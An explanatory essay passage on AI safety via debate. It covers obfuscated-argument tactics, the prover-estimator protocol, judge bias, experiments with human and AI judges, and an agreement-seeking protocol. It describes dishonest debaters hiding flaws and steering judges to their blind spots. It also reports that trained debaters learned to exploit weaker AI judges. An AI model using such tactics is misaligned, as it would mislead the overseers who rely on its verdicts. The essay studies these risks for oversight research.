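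Holding debaters to one claim revealed that the claims were ambiguous, so a debater under attack could say they had meant something else. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't adjust its meaning to avoid the attack. AI systems are easy to copy in this way, but with humans the researchers had to approximate it, for example by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

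### Obfuscated arguments

In the sum example, Alice can tell which half Bob has wrong. If she couldn't, she would have to guess, and a wrong guess would move the debate to a claim Bob has right. A dishonest debater can deliberately put an opponent in this position, as Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020).

One of their recipes uses only elementary logic. The dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, F. He picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false as far as anybody knows, and makes two claims:

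1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, so one of them must be false. It is the second claim if A is true and the first if A is false. The honest debater knows there is a mistake but doesn't know which claim contains it. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, and one is false. An honest debater who guesses at every split will find it about once in a thousand debates. In the other debates, the judge checks the last claim, finds it true, and gives the win to the dishonest debater.

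Their other illustration is a number too hard to factor. A quick test proves that it isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. To reliably attack the false half of this claim, the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number.

The judge can't simply trust a debater who says, "There's a mistake in there somewhere, though I can't find it," because a dishonest debater can say this about a perfectly good argument. Checking individual steps is little help, since every step the judge checks will be correct in a sound argument and almost every step will be correct in an obfuscated one. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments about physics as trees of claims, each tree had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. At the ends of the branches, the largest gap between the debaters'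 probabilities was about 100% versus 96%. To favour the honest side there, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example was a real threat, because the two sides' arguments look so different that a judge could learn to distrust the obfuscated kind. They were more worried about physics because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. Such arguments undermine the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, on which the 2018 proposal depends. A debater with unlimited computing power would still find the flaw. With realistic debaters, they concluded, people can essentially trust only conclusions that a debater has enough computing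 power to verify in full. They had hoped for much more, since the point of narrowing the debate was to avoid going through the whole argument.

One response is to give up the shortcut. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) objected that the original theory requires the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. In their protocols, honesty takes only slightly more computing than solving the problem directly, and the honest side has the advantage even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a drawback in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which is that the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that humans could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail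 to answer any plausible criticism beforehand.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then proposed a protocol that keeps the narrowing and gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the "prover", makes the argument. Bob, the "estimator", no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. In the version of July 2026, for which three new co-authors corrected an error in the main theorem, a debate runs like this:

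1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the closer Bob's probability is to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
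4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the protocol works out what it implies for the claim. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new figures differ from his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
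6. In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice and Bob win or lose according to how Bob's probability compares with the judge's answer.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor in each round, so what happens close to the judge counts most.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on all ten of its subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 90% chance, which is consistent because he is certain that one of the ten is false. Alice now has to find a probability that is wrong. Suppose she picks a subclaim, says Bob's 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. She has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 because the subclaim is true, and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9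 = 0, so the hidden flaw gives her no advantage even though Bob can't locate it.

The general proof shows that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, with not too much more computing than she uses. In the proven bound, his workload grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so each round can have only a few. The two must also know much the same things. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory treats them as the same model or similar ones. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

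If Alice is right and knows the answers to her subclaims, Bob does best to agree with her. He can deny her the small opening reward by calling her claim false, but he then has to contradict himself in a later round or contradict the judge in the last one, where the stakes are higher. So when both play well, Bob's probabilities should match Alice's answer. The judge doesn't wait for them to agree, and Bob loses more if he stubbornly disagrees.

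### The stability assumption

The last step in that reasoning can fail. Suppose again that the main claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, but now they all are. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as before, 0% for the main claim and 90% for each subclaim. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim, so Alice can't win much from him on any of them.

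Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever someone's beliefs give each subclaim at most an ε chance of coming out wrong, they give the conclusion at most a ρ × ε chance of coming out wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because ten small chances of error can add up. Overlapping evidence can have a lower ρ. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority. If they picked that quarter at random, each favourable study would have a one-in-four chance of being discredited and the conclusion would certainly be overturned, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

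ρ is also the factor by which the stakes grow each round, and it determines how expensive training is. Over d rounds, developers need on the order of ρ to the power of d debates before they see a useful signal. With five rounds this is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, and 100,000 if ρ is 10. An argument with ten subclaims at each of five levels has 100,000 claims at the bottom, so in that case narrowing has saved nothing over checking them all.

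Alice may know the right answer but have no sufficiently stable argument for it. She then loses on average, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe this outcome as no answer, which they point out is safer than a false one. Her loss doesn't show that her claim is false. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, which is fine for training but less reassuring to someone who wants a verdict on a particular proposal.

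Researchers disagree about how much progress this represents. Barnes commented under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced the first version. She admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had described the difficulty of telling honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She thought the protocol failed on their original examples, and that stability ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition does not strictly rule out such arguments, but it makes them harder to accommodate because ρ rises with the number of steps. Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute questioned Barnes's assessment. He thought the result should be significant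 news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, because they had not realised that these arguments only threaten a protocol's ability to accept true answers.

Barnes seems right about the original problem. Pfau's point matters too, because a judge is much better off often getting no answer than often getting a false one. How often each happens is an empirical question, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their theory does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

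### A path down to something checkable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a realistic question that debate can narrow to a fact a human can check. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes the step where the code calls a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company is running a different version. A human can look up the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

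A judge can decide when each claim depends on a smaller one, the debaters can tell where they disagree, and the last claim is something the judge can check, such as a version number. If there is nothing to check, skill in debating doesn't help. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Barnes and colleagues had to drop a question about how a slinky behaves, although videos showed the answer clearly. Neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation for the behavior, so the honest debater had no argument to break down. Experts are often in this position. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence comes partly from experience and intuition.

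Buhl and colleagues imagine using debate to train an AI that does research inside an AI company, and they limit the questions it may receive. It can work on how an AI agent should store context while operating a computer, for example, but not on questions that involve value judgements. A debate about which line of safety research deserves more money might narrow over several rounds to a claim about how some future system will behave, which the judge cannot look up.

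## What must be true of the judge for the verdict to be reliable?

If the debaters don't have to agree, the verdict is only as reliable as the judge's decision on the last claim. So far that claim has been a number in a list or the version of a software library, and few people would get those wrong. Claims about alignment are harder to judge, and most judges might get some of them wrong in the same way.

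Yudkowsky put this objection to Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, in their ILIAD debate in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by looking for disagreements and immediately found a large one. Yudkowsky thought that current human institutions could not align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

In *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), Yudkowsky recounts asking Irving what happens if human judges accept some bad steps in a correlated way. He argued that any method of getting reliable answers from unreliable parts assumes that the parts' errors cancel out somewhere, and he thought this was false of people judging arguments. Since debate wouldn't work if all the judges flipped coins, he then asked what property judges need that coins lack, other than being statistically unbiased.

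By this account, Irving said it was a good question and that he might need to get back to Yudkowsky about it. One person who was there also remembers him having no clear answer. His lack of a clear answer then is weak evidence about whether one exists, since people often think of answers later. Yudkowsky adds that several people at the conference changed their minds because of this exchange, although by his own argument an audience's reaction to a debate should carry little weight.

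### What coin flips lack

Suppose 101 judges decide independently between two answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each judge has a 45% chance instead, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, which is much worse than asking one judge. With 1,001 of these judges, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time. If each judge has a 50% chance, the majority also has a 50% chance, however many judges there are.

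A first answer to Yudkowsky's question is therefore that a judge must be more likely to be right than wrong. A small advantage is enough in principle, but it requires many judges. If each judge is right 51% of the time, it takes roughly 10,500 of them to match the reliability of 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time.

For a majority vote to be reliable, judges must be right more than half the time on each question, and their average accuracy can hide questions where they aren't. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on seven questions out of ten, and 25% of the time on the other three. A single judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 independent judges will almost always be right on the seven questions and almost always wrong on the three, so it is right about 70% of the time, and adding more judges won't help.

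A debate can make this worse, because the debaters influence which claim the judge decides. A dishonest debater who knows the three bad questions will try to steer the debate to one of them. Verdicts therefore need to do more than carry some information about the truth, which one reader of the essay proposed as the standard. The verdicts of a judge who is wrong 90% of the time carry plenty of information, but nobody can use it without knowing when to reverse them.

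*Cat-Belling Problems* grants that a crowd of fallible judges works if the majority is always right. Yudkowsky objects that real majorities are often wrong. He says communities of scholars have generally been unable to tell which of them had the right argument until an experiment settled it. As a recent example, he cites a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered $50,000 in prizes for essays disputing its estimates. At the time, it put the median arrival of human-level AI at 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at 5%. He says every prize went to an essay arguing for later dates or lower risk.

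The contest is suggestive, but it wasn't much like an AI safety debate. Nobody had to answer an opponent or break a claim into parts, and a judge can give a prize to an essay without believing its conclusion. One reader pointed out that mathematicians mostly settle questions by reading one another's arguments, without experiments, and that this works well. Mathematics is presumably the easy case, since its steps are small and its experts agree on which steps are valid. Yudkowsky's claim seems too broad for questions of that kind, but it could still be right about alignment.

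He also thinks he can reject debate without studying the details of a protocol. He compares it to a spaceship drive that was once claimed to push itself forward without pushing anything back. Every interaction inside the machine conserves momentum, so no arrangement of parts can break that rule. A commenter replied that a critic may demand to know which step breaks the rule only if there is an invariant, something that no ordinary step can change. Momentum is an invariant, but it is much less clear that bias is. A judge's bias about the whole question need not carry over to its parts. In the earlier example of adding eight numbers, a judge might start out convinced that Bob's total is right and still see that the last number is an 8.

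### Human judges who start out wrong

Every experiment below scores verdicts against known answers, so the results apply directly only to questions that have them.

The first clear successes of debate depended on hidden information. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a long text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, partly because the debaters could quote the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weaker AI judges the full problem in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and found smaller gains. Judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

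Carro and colleagues came closer to Yudkowsky's question by testing judges who began with false beliefs. They wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten little-known developments, such as mirror life. They recruited 507 people online across their experiments, and in each condition about half started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed would tend to accept the false statement that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, rather than an existing market.

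Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither knew what the judge believed. People chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

Participants went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. If each had been an independent judge with a 41.3% chance of being right, a majority of 101 would have been right about 4% of the time. With a 57.6% chance, it would have been right about 94% of the time. So debate can, at least on average, move people from below 50% accuracy, where adding judges makes the majority verdict less reliable, to above 50%, where adding judges makes it more reliable.

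Nobody should expect 94% from a real crowd, though. The 57.6% is an average over many questions, and most readers may still have been wrong on some of them after the debate. Yudkowsky's objection depends on how many questions were like that, which can't be determined from the average.

Carro and colleagues tested small groups by combining individual answers into majority votes, which were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the best result in the study. This is better than a single judge, but about a third of the verdicts were still wrong.

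Letting the judges talk to one another did not make them more accurate. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, 63.0% of individual answers were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Someone with several human judges should probably let them vote separately.

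The researchers also tested whether people learned more than which debater to believe. Some participants read a debate about one statement and then judged a different pair on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with no benefit.

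### AI judges

A human can't judge the thousands of debates that training would need, so weaker AI models would do much of the judging. The same study gives little reason to rely on them. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that change was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

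The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so this is a poor test of whether a judge can supervise someone who knows more. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. When given the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% after them. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, which is still very low. However, a model given such an instruction may just be following it, so its failure to change its answer is not quite the same as a person's failure to give up a mistaken belief.

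Adding AI judges didn't help much either. Voting panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of these judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, so they were likely to make the same mistakes.

Discussion among the copies lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach consensus. This was mainly because panels that began with a correct majority often abandoned the correct answer, and their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When consensus wasn't required, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority. They seem to have followed the majority more than the argument, since minority judges with the true belief gave in more often than those with the false one.

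Mixing different models improved this. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models, each with a different invented background, rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while the corresponding panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. As the majority calculation predicts, diversity helps because different judges are less likely to share an error, but it can't remove an error that all the models have.

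Elasky and colleagues got better results when AI judges had something they could check. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the proposer argued without a critic.

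The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself (consultancy / debate) |
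|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the last two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge, if at all, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, it isn't possible to tell from these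 five which matters more.

Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. The gain also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the 14.0-point gain in the first row to 7.3 points.

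A coin can't check anything, so a judge's ability to check is part of an answer to Yudkowsky. It also helps explain why the two studies disagree about AI judges. A judge can run through a program or compare a grid with a proposed rule, but a judge reading about aviation policy in the 1970s has little to go on except its memory and the debaters' claims.

But the critic in this experiment was free to state its own view and was not asked to mislead the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A judge that does about as well as an honest critic is useful, but the experiment doesn't show how that judge would do against a critic trying to mislead it. Carro and colleagues did assign a debater to the false side, and their AI judges did much worse, though on a very different kind of question.

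### Can a protocol work around a biased judge?

If the judge is biased, a protocol might still get the right verdict by asking differently, most simply by rephrasing the question. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right on each of three wordings, and the errors are independent, at least two of the three answers will be right about 78% of the time. This helps with mistakes that come from the wording. Yudkowsky doubts that a suitable set of wordings always exists, and the supersonic example supports him. Someone who thinks those aircraft never flew will tend to get many questions about them wrong under any wording, because the error comes from the belief.

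The "surprisingly popular" method asks judges for their answer and for a guess at what others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than they predicted. Suppose 65 judges out of 100 find an argument sound and 35 find a flaw in it. The 35 know the flaw is easy to miss, so they expect about 40% of judges to see it. The other 65 expect about 10% to object. On average, the judges predict that roughly 20% will call the argument flawed, but 35% do, so the method picks "flawed".

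This gets a right answer from a wrong majority, which counts against the comparison with conservation of momentum. But it works only if an informed minority of judges sees the flaw and realises that most others won't. The 35 could also be wrong, for example if they share an eccentric theory and know that it is unpopular.

Cross-examination stops debaters from changing what they meant, but it doesn't make the judge better at deciding the claim. The experiments give little reason to expect much from more questioning or argument alone. In the consultancy condition of the human and AI study, the judge could question the adviser, and accuracy still didn't improve. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy. Removing the rebuttals from their debates also changed little. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only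 the critic's opening gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. None of these experiments tested cross-examination of a saved copy, which could still do better.

Judges could also abstain when they are unsure, which is useful if confidence tracks accuracy. In people it does to some extent. Carro and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Across the relevant debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, so using only those would mean discarding almost three quarters of the verdicts, and a quarter of the remaining ones would still be wrong.

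Accepting only high-confidence verdicts improves accuracy considerably, but it leaves most questions unanswered. It helps less against a shared bias, because people often feel sure of the things they are biased about. The participants were overconfident, since they were right only about three times in four when they rated their confidence at 85 or more. Even a perfectly calibrated judge, whose 90% verdicts are right 90% of the time, is calibrated only on average over some set of questions. A dishonest debater who can choose the question will look for one on which the judge is confident and wrong.

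The most promising response to judge bias is to break the argument into steps on which the judge has no bias. A judge who badly wants a project to be safe may still be impartial about whether a test used the right data, particularly if they don't know which side the answer favours. But using smaller steps doesn't always make the verdict more reliable. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 5% chance of being one that almost every judge gets wrong, the chance that the argument contains at least one such step is about 40%. Asking more judges won't lower that figure, and a debater needs only one such step to win with a false answer or to attack a true one.

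Both sides can exploit this, however. A trained debater with the right answer would also know which steps judges get wrong, and could choose an argument that avoids them. So the judge doesn't have to be right about everything. Roughly, two things have to hold:

1. For every right answer, there is an argument whose steps the judge will accept even after the opponent has attacked them.
2. Every argument for a wrong answer contains a step that the judge will reject once the opponent points it out.

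These two conditions answer the question about coins more fully, since coins meet neither. They are also weaker than requiring a judge without biases. The debaters must also be able to find the right steps, and obfuscated arguments can make this difficult. No experiment has shown that human judges meet these conditions on disputed questions about alignment. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate could turn a fuzzy judgement into smaller claims, but their experiments don't test this.

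### Concepts the judge does not have

Even an unbiased judge can fail if they don't understand the claim. *Cat-Belling Problems* alludes to a joke about finding the length of the Emperor of China's nose by polling people who have never seen him. Averaging a million guesses gives a precise number that carries no information about the nose. Debaters can do better than a poll because they can show the judge evidence, but only if the judge can use it.

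The puzzle results are somewhat encouraging. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, yet it became much better at judging a stronger model's solutions once a critic pointed out what to look at. The judge didn't need to be able to find the answer, but the criticism was about grids and rules, which it could already interpret.

Suppose instead that an AI explains a safety result with a concept it has invented for describing what happens inside neural networks. It can define the concept in words the judge knows, and its opponent can attack the definition. A definition is enough for some concepts. For example, anyone who learns what a prime number is can check whether 91 is one. But some concepts take experience to apply. A doctor can explain to a patient in a minute what a suspicious shadow on an X-ray is, but the patient still won't be able to recognise one reliably, because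 that skill comes from seeing thousands of X-rays. If two doctors disagree about the shadow, the patient can only go by which one sounds more trustworthy.

One reader of the essay suggested choosing judges who could have worked out a good alignment plan themselves, given enough time. Such judges would presumably have the necessary concepts, or be able to acquire them, and the debate would only save them time. Yudkowsky replied that the people who debated AI timelines were not moving towards the right answer, so more time would not have helped them. He added that an AI able to solve alignment could also fool him about whether it had. Another reader questioned whether this follows, since an AI might become able to solve alignment before it became able to fool him.

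Another commenter under *Cat-Belling Problems*, also very sceptical of debate, thought the objection applied to any plan that lacks good decision-makers. If an average member of the public is the judge, debate is hopeless, but so is alignment research by humans, because somebody still has to decide which researchers are right. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes leaving the research to humans instead, but it doesn't make the verdict any more reliable. Yudkowsky's answer to such comparisons was that nobody will grade alignment on a curve.

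Human researchers mostly don't spend their careers learning which mistakes one particular judge makes, but training rewards a debater for exactly that. Neither of the two 2026 experiments trained its debaters, so both may understate the problem. Carro and colleagues cite two recent studies that did. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less exploitation of flaws in the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

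## What happens when AI debaters are asked to reach agreement?

A debate protocol might work better with weak judges if it gives them less to decide. Jiang and colleagues took this idea from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties settle a dispute themselves. In their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, they ask both debaters to look for the right answer together, and neither has to defend a fixed side.

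### Keep your answer or adopt the other

A discussion runs like this:

1. Each debater answers a multiple-choice question alone and gives four or five steps of reasoning. The discussion goes ahead only if the answers differ.
2. Each debater reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every conflict between the two, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and names the side with the stronger argument on each. These conflicts are the candidate cruxes.
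3. Each debater updates its view, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to five turns.
5. The judge reads the final positions, along with a note on whether the debaters agree, and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer that both debaters support.

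In one example, the debaters were asked which intermediate result helps to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, but its working used only three of the four numbers. The debaters move at the same time, and on the first turn each adopted the other's answer. Claude dropped a complete solution, calling it "overly complex". On the second turn they swapped back. On the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again, while Claude stayed with 3/7 and pointed out that 3 × 7 + 3 leaves a 7 unused. The judge accepted 3/7.

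Claude took three turns to raise the crucial point, the unused 7. If GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn, the discussion would have ended there with both debaters agreeing on 6.

### The accuracy formula and Theorem 3

The discussion can end in a truth-consensus, an agreement trap or an impasse. Jiang and colleagues' formula for the judge's accuracy adds up the two main ways of getting a right verdict:

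accuracy ≈ P(truth-consensus) × P(judge accepts the agreed answer) + P(impasse) × P(judge picks the right side)

A judge will rarely get an agreement trap right, since it would have to reject the shared answer and find the correct one unaided. Suppose 100 discussions end in 60 truth-consensuses, 30 agreement traps and 10 impasses. A judge who accepts every agreement is right 65 times if it guesses in the impasses and 70 times if it resolves them all correctly. When debaters nearly always agree, a better judge improves accuracy very little unless it can spot the traps.

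Theorem 3 states that, for a weak enough judge, Disagreement Resolution is at least as accurate as standard debate if the debaters are "reasonably calibrated". Standard debate always ends in an impasse, and a judge who understands nothing will pick the right side half the time. So Disagreement Resolution is more accurate if the debaters reach the right answer more than half the time. The proof shows when they do by using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a debater's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If each debater's score is at most β, both finish on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β.

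This asks for much more than calibration in the ordinary sense. A debater who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.24. For 1 − 8β to exceed 50%, the score has to be below 0.0625, and a calibrated debater with constant confidence would have to be right more than 93% of the time to achieve that. Averaged over all their moves, the four models in the experiment scored between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as a debater who always says 50%. At that level the theorem guarantees nothing. (The formal definition also seems to contain a slip. It compares a debater's confidence in the true answer with whether the debater chose that answer, so one who is certain of a falsehood and sticks to it gets a perfect score. The proof works if confidence means confidence in the debater's own answer.)

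The theorem therefore shows little more than that a weak judge should defer to debaters who are nearly always right, so the case for the protocol depends on the experiment.

### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues used three sets of expert-level questions: GPQA, which covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry; SuperGPQA, which spans 285 disciplines; and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed 367 of these, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking discussed the other 253. The main judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which averaged 19.6% accuracy when they answered alone.

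The researchers compared the protocol with a five-round debate between fixed sides. They also tested "double consultancy", in which each model argues for its answer without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge reads both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two judges.

| Debaters | Questions | Stronger debater alone | Two separate opinions | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
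|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude | GPQA | 60 | 57 | 57 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, Claude | SuperGPQA | 69 | 64 | 60 | 65 |
| GPT-4o, Claude | Humanity's Last Exam | 64 | 57 | 40 | 38 |
| GLM, Kimi | GPQA | 65 | 56 | 58 | 76 |
| GLM, Kimi | SuperGPQA | 68 | 55 | 44 | 66 |
| GLM, Kimi | Humanity's Last Exam | 61 | 53 | 37 | 61 |

Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate. Disagreement Resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of debaters, questions and judge, and in eight of them the difference was statistically significant. In a further comparison using GPT-4o and Claude, Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points ahead with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind with the two stronger tiers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from the conflict itself.

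Debate did badly here, given that one of the two answers was always right and a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. It also did worse than two separate opinions, which averaged 57.0%, so reading the debaters' replies to each other seems to have made these judges less accurate. This is evidence against debate between untrained models with very weak judges, but weaker evidence against debate as its inventors proposed it, with debaters trained on a judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues point out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Debate can look artificially weak for the same reason when a debater sees its mistake in the second round and has to defend it for three more.

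### Who decides when the debaters agree?

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the debaters agreed in 607 of the 619 completed discussions, and at least 96% of the time on every question set. The judge was told to check whether the shared reasoning was sound and to override the agreed answer if it wasn't, but it adopted that answer 605 times. More than 200 of the agreements were wrong, and the judge overrode at most two of those.

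The stronger debater in each pair averaged 64.6% alone, slightly more than the whole protocol. Anyone who knew which model was stronger could have asked it directly and skipped the discussion and the judge. Disagreement Resolution clearly beat the stronger debater alone only on GPQA.

A user may not know which model is stronger, though, and Jiang and colleagues ran a second test that is more favourable to their protocol. It used a smaller sample in which each debater started out right about half the time, so relying on either model would give 50%. Averaged over the same 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution scored about 59% and debate about 42%. The discussion must therefore have moved the debaters towards the truth more often than away from it, which is the paper's best evidence that seeking agreement is useful. The exception was GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where the discussion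 lowered accuracy to 34–36%.

The models' individual moves help explain why the pairs differed. We can use the reported shares of each kind of move to calculate how often a model switched when it had the right answer and when it had the wrong one.

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
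| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched answers almost every time, whether its original answer was right or wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Kimi was much readier to give up wrong answers than right ones, and its pair did best. Instructing a debater to seek agreement or to resist it made little difference to accuracy on GPQA, which stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%.

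If the judge accepts nearly every agreement, the debater who yields less decides the answer. This works well when that debater is usually right, but a dishonest debater could exploit it by never yielding. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate. That comparison seems too generous to their protocol, because the opponent in a zero-sum debate at least has a motive to expose a lie. Here, an agreeable opponent may adopt the lie, and the judge then sees no dispute. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards in 2018 for much the same reason.

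### How much is an agreement worth?

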